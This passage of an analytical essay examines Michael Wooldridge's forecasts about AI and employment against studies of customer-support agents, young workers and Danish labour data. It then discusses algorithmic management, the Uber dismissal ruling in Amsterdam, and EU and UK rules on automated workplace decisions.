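*Generative AI at Work* (2025) also gives careful evidence on what AI does for agents who keep their jobs. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. The assistant suggested replies, and the agent decided whether to use them. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. The arithmetic is the same as in radiology. If each agent resolves 15% more problems an hour, the company needs 13% fewer hours for the same number of problems. Demand for scans grows when they become cheaper or faster, but few people are likely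 to call their gas supplier more often because the service has improved.

### Young workers and programmers

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from workers at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track the employment of millions of workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared age groups within them. The first version of the paper found that, between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to those in less exposed ones. Among software developers of that age, it fell by nearly 20%. Customer service showed a similar pattern. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

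Economists disagree about the cause. The fall began around when ChatGPT came out, but American interest rates had also just risen sharply, and technology companies were shedding staff after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues controlled for anything that affected a whole firm at once, and still found the pattern when they left out technology companies. This answers much of the objection that these other factors caused the fall, but not all of it, because a firm short of money may stop hiring beginners before it cuts other jobs, and beginners in exposed occupations may be the easiest to do without.

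In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025). They linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records of pay and hours in eleven exposed occupations, including office clerks, customer support staff and software developers. Users of the tools saved about 3% of their working time on average, which would explain why earnings and hours barely changed. The two studies can be reconciled, because following people already in work is a good way to find out whether AI has cut their pay but can miss the graduates whom firms decided not to hire. The Danish data also end before AI agents became capable of long tasks.

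The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations across the United States was changing only slightly faster than during earlier technological changes, and that the shift had started before ChatGPT. Frey's assessment nine months later was much the same. These findings support Wooldridge's view that AI would not quickly make huge numbers of people redundant, and the American payroll data support his pessimism about call centres. But the payroll data fit less well with his emphasis on work changing rather than disappearing, at least for beginners.

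Jones (2026) suggests in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that beginners might suffer first because AI may be absorbing the routine work they used to learn on. Jones, who runs career programmes at a San Francisco hospital and university, offers no figures for this, and competition for radiology training places suggests that young doctors have not been put off. The idea is more plausible in software, because a company can stop hiring juniors whenever it likes. If many companies do, they will eventually run short of the experienced programmers who now check what AI produces.

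Wooldridge did not foresee that programmers would be among the first affected. In 2020 he was looking for jobs made up of quick, simple decisions, and programming does not fit that description. He also missed translation, although he had given automatic speech translation as an example of a new product in 2017.

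## AI as a manager, and general-purpose AI, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2023, Wooldridge told *The Guardian* that this was the first year of "mass market, general purpose AI tools", and that they felt like the AI people had been promised in films, books and computer games. Cape Towner reported that he also warned in the interview that AI could become a terrible boss. The arrival of general-purpose tools weakens part of his earlier case about jobs. His warning about bosses concerns people who remain employed.

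### What ChatGPT changed

Wooldridge's 2017 forecast assumed that AI would be narrow, and narrow AI is an expensive way to automate small tasks. An employer has to collect examples of the task and pay someone to train a system on them, which makes sense only if many people do the task often. It makes sense for reading X-rays but not for rewording an angry letter, although office workers spend hours on things like that. A general-purpose tool can do these tasks without anyone building a system for each, so it may save time on most of a job at once.

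Suppose eight clerks each work 40 hours a week on twenty tasks of two hours each. If narrow systems take over two of the tasks, they free 4 hours per clerk, or 32 in all, which is less than one full-time job, so probably nobody leaves. If a general-purpose tool halves the time needed for fifteen of the tasks, it frees 15 hours per clerk, or 120 in all, which is three full-time jobs. Every task still needs a clerk, but the office needs only five clerks unless the amount of work grows. Wooldridge could therefore be right that AI changes most work and still be too relaxed about redundancies.

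He kept to his forecast in 2023. In a BBC Science Focus interview that December, *Would you swear at ChatGPT if it had a head?*, he recalled that people in the 1970s had feared pocket calculators would stop children learning arithmetic. Mathematics survived, and calculators relieved people of tedious work. He guessed that in the long run AI would be "just another tool" of the same sort.

Wooldridge's comparison with the calculator is a weak guide to jobs, though he was answering a question about homework and not offering a full theory of employment. Calculators do arithmetic, which is a small part of most jobs, but electronic calculation threatened the comptometer operators, whose whole job was to work mechanical adding machines. The calculator is also a very narrow tool, and Wooldridge had just pointed out that ChatGPT is not narrow.

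Teaching was the only occupation Wooldridge called safe "for the foreseeable future". He told BBC Science Focus that it had absorbed endless new technology and was still much as it had been 200 years ago. He would have been nervous about letting AI mark work because it made so many mistakes, though he thought it could do so eventually. The history is less reassuring when applied to AI, because none of the earlier technologies could answer a pupil's question, and he described AI tutors as the dream of the field. A school also has to keep thirty children safe and reasonably attentive, which is probably a better reason to expect teachers to keep their jobs.

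Wooldridge had already seen general-purpose AI make some expert work obsolete. He told Evans (2023), in *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, that large language models had affected all ten research groups in his Oxford department. Some had rewritten their plans, and others were "wrapping up because the work just isn't relevant anymore". ChatGPT had made the researchers' questions less worth asking, but it had not done their work for them, so this is not automation in the usual sense. Wooldridge did not say whether anyone had lost a job, and he drew no lesson about employment.

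### The boss who reads every email

Wooldridge described to *The Guardian* an AI boss that would monitor every email, give continual feedback and perhaps decide who gets fired. He said that "prototypical examples" of such tools were already available and that he found them "very, very disturbing".

This is a fear of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. It differs from a fear of unemployment because nearly all the harm falls on people who still have jobs. A housing officer might spend twenty minutes on the phone with a tenant in distress. A supervisor might know why the call ran long, but software that compares call lengths would record it as slow, and the officer would learn to hang up sooner. The officer would lose some privacy, the freedom to judge what a call needs, and the standing of a trusted employee. Retraining or a universal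 basic income would do little to remedy those losses.

The two fears affect each other. A worker who expects AI to shrink the occupation will put up with more from an intrusive employer than one who can easily leave for another job.

Wooldridge had held this worry since at least 2020, when he published *The Road to Conscious Machines* and spoke to ACM of "alienation in labor". Karl Marx used "alienation" to describe the condition of workers who have no say over what they make or how. He had factories in mind, and the obvious equivalent in 2020 was the warehouse, where a scanner can time each item a worker picks.

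Language models extend the problem to offices. Older software could count emails, but somebody had to read them to judge their quality. If ten people each send 40 emails a day, a manager who spends a minute on each email needs six hours and forty minutes, so no manager does it. A language model can summarise and grade all 400 for very little money. The general-purpose tools that Wooldridge compared to pocket calculators therefore also make his email-reading AI boss practical.

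The Royal Institution announced in *The truth about Artificial Intelligence to be revealed in CHRISTMAS LECTURES* that Wooldridge's 2023 lectures would discuss "machines that operate as our boss at work". He added that advances in AI "could create losers as well as winners", but did not say who the losers might be.

The subject seems to have shrunk or dropped out by the time of the broadcast. The Royal Institution's fairly detailed summaries of the three lectures mention neither machine bosses nor jobs. The third lecture, on the future of AI, covered bias, fake news, deepfakes and autonomous weapons, and included a ride in a driverless car, which the summary discusses in terms of road safety rather than drivers' work. The Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 3/3* lists ten guest contributors, including Paul Newman of the driverless vehicle company Oxa and the Berkeley computer scientist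 Stuart Russell, but no trade unionists or labour economists.

### Where software already manages people

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, thinks AI has changed work most through management. In Magdalen College's *Artificial intelligence*, he argues that employers mainly use AI to organise, monitor and evaluate work rather than to do it. Automated systems help to decide whom to hire, who does which task and by when, and they can trigger warnings, reviews and dismissals. He says this happens to workers across the economic spectrum, not only to those in precarious jobs. Magdalen College says several multinationals have reported using algorithms to support such functions. Firms can use this software without letting it make the decisions, however, and using a program to draw up the shift rota hardly amounts to oppressive management.

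Software had already played a part in dismissals by the time Wooldridge spoke. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic. Wooldridge was right that early versions existed, but "prototypical" was if anything too mild, because people had already lost income through such a system.

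### What it does to workers

Suppose a copywriter gets a message halfway through the morning saying they haven't written enough slogans. If a manager sent it, the copywriter can explain that they spent the first hour reading the client's brief, and the manager may accept that. But if the message came from software that counts slogans, there may be nobody to explain this to, and the sensible response is to write more slogans of lower quality.

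The continual feedback Wooldridge warned about need not be bad. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an AI assistant that advised customer support agents throughout the day. The agents could ignore its advice, which made it more like a colleague than a supervisor. It would feel very different if the company disciplined agents for ignoring the advice.

Employers have a reasonable case for some of this. Software can apply the same standard to everybody, while a human manager may have favourites. It can also spot a driver who has been on the road for too long, and an accurate record can protect a worker against a false accusation.

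But workers can game the software. Stella Pachidi told Cambridge Judge Business School in 2018 that some were feeding algorithms false data to reach their targets, which may leave an employer knowing less about the work than before. Others actually change how they work, like the housing officer who learns to hang up. In *The real risk of AI*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* asks whether the danger is "that we are robotising ourselves".

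### What the law requires

European Union data protection law already restricts decisions made by software alone that seriously affect someone, such as a dismissal. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned most AI that infers workers' emotions. The Act classes systems that monitor staff or inform decisions on promotion and dismissal as high-risk, so employers must tell workers about them and assign people to oversee them. These duties were scheduled to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

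A separate directive covers platforms such as Uber, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account.

Britain relies on general data protection and employment law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. An employer may let software make a significant decision, but must tell the worker and let them contest it and ask for a person to review it. These rules don't stop a firm from using AI to grade emails and having a manager sign the dismissal letter. Much depends on whether the manager really considers the case, which was the problem in Amsterdam.

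### What he has said about jobs since 2024

Wooldridge has said little about jobs since 2024. His Faraday Prize Lecture of 18 February 2026 was called "This is not the AI we were promised", almost the opposite of his 2023 remark. According to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he argued that chatbots are remarkable but inconsistent, and lack any real engagement with the world. Neither that account nor the abstract in the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) mentions employment. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) focuses on his fear that commercial haste will cause a disaster, and Hertford College's *Life Lessons from Game Theory* describes his May 2026 book without mentioning jobs.

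A podcast from the business school IMD, *The real story of AI's rise from winters to workplaces*, came closer to the subject. Bonnet (2025) writes in the introduction that AI "quietly erodes certain roles", but this is the school's wording, not Wooldridge's.

Wooldridge (2025) made his clearest statement in a list of risks in *AI will book your holiday, but won’t clean your kitchen… yet*, an article for executives. He wrote that society faced serious questions about roles that are automatable, "such as coding and other repeatable tasks". Coding was a new example, as in 2020 he had named form-processing and scripted calls. He gave no numbers or dates, and did not say whether he still doubted that AI would make huge numbers of people redundant.

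He also wrote that no AI could yet do what a minimum-wage worker can, because no robot could walk into an unfamiliar house and clean the kitchen. That is a good point about physical work, but many low-paid people work on the phone. Earlier in the article he recommended AI agents that handle banking enquiries and others that could improve planning applications. These agents would do work similar to the call-centre and form-processing jobs he had worried about in 2020, but he presented them as business opportunities without mentioning the people who do those jobs.

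The article is also in some tension with Wooldridge's warning about AI bosses. In it, he urged executives to feed all their emails and meeting minutes into a language model to bring the firm's "corporate memory to life". He meant this as a way to find useful information, not to judge staff. But a firm that does this has built most of what the email-reading AI boss he warned about would need, and he did not suggest any limit on what managers might ask the model.
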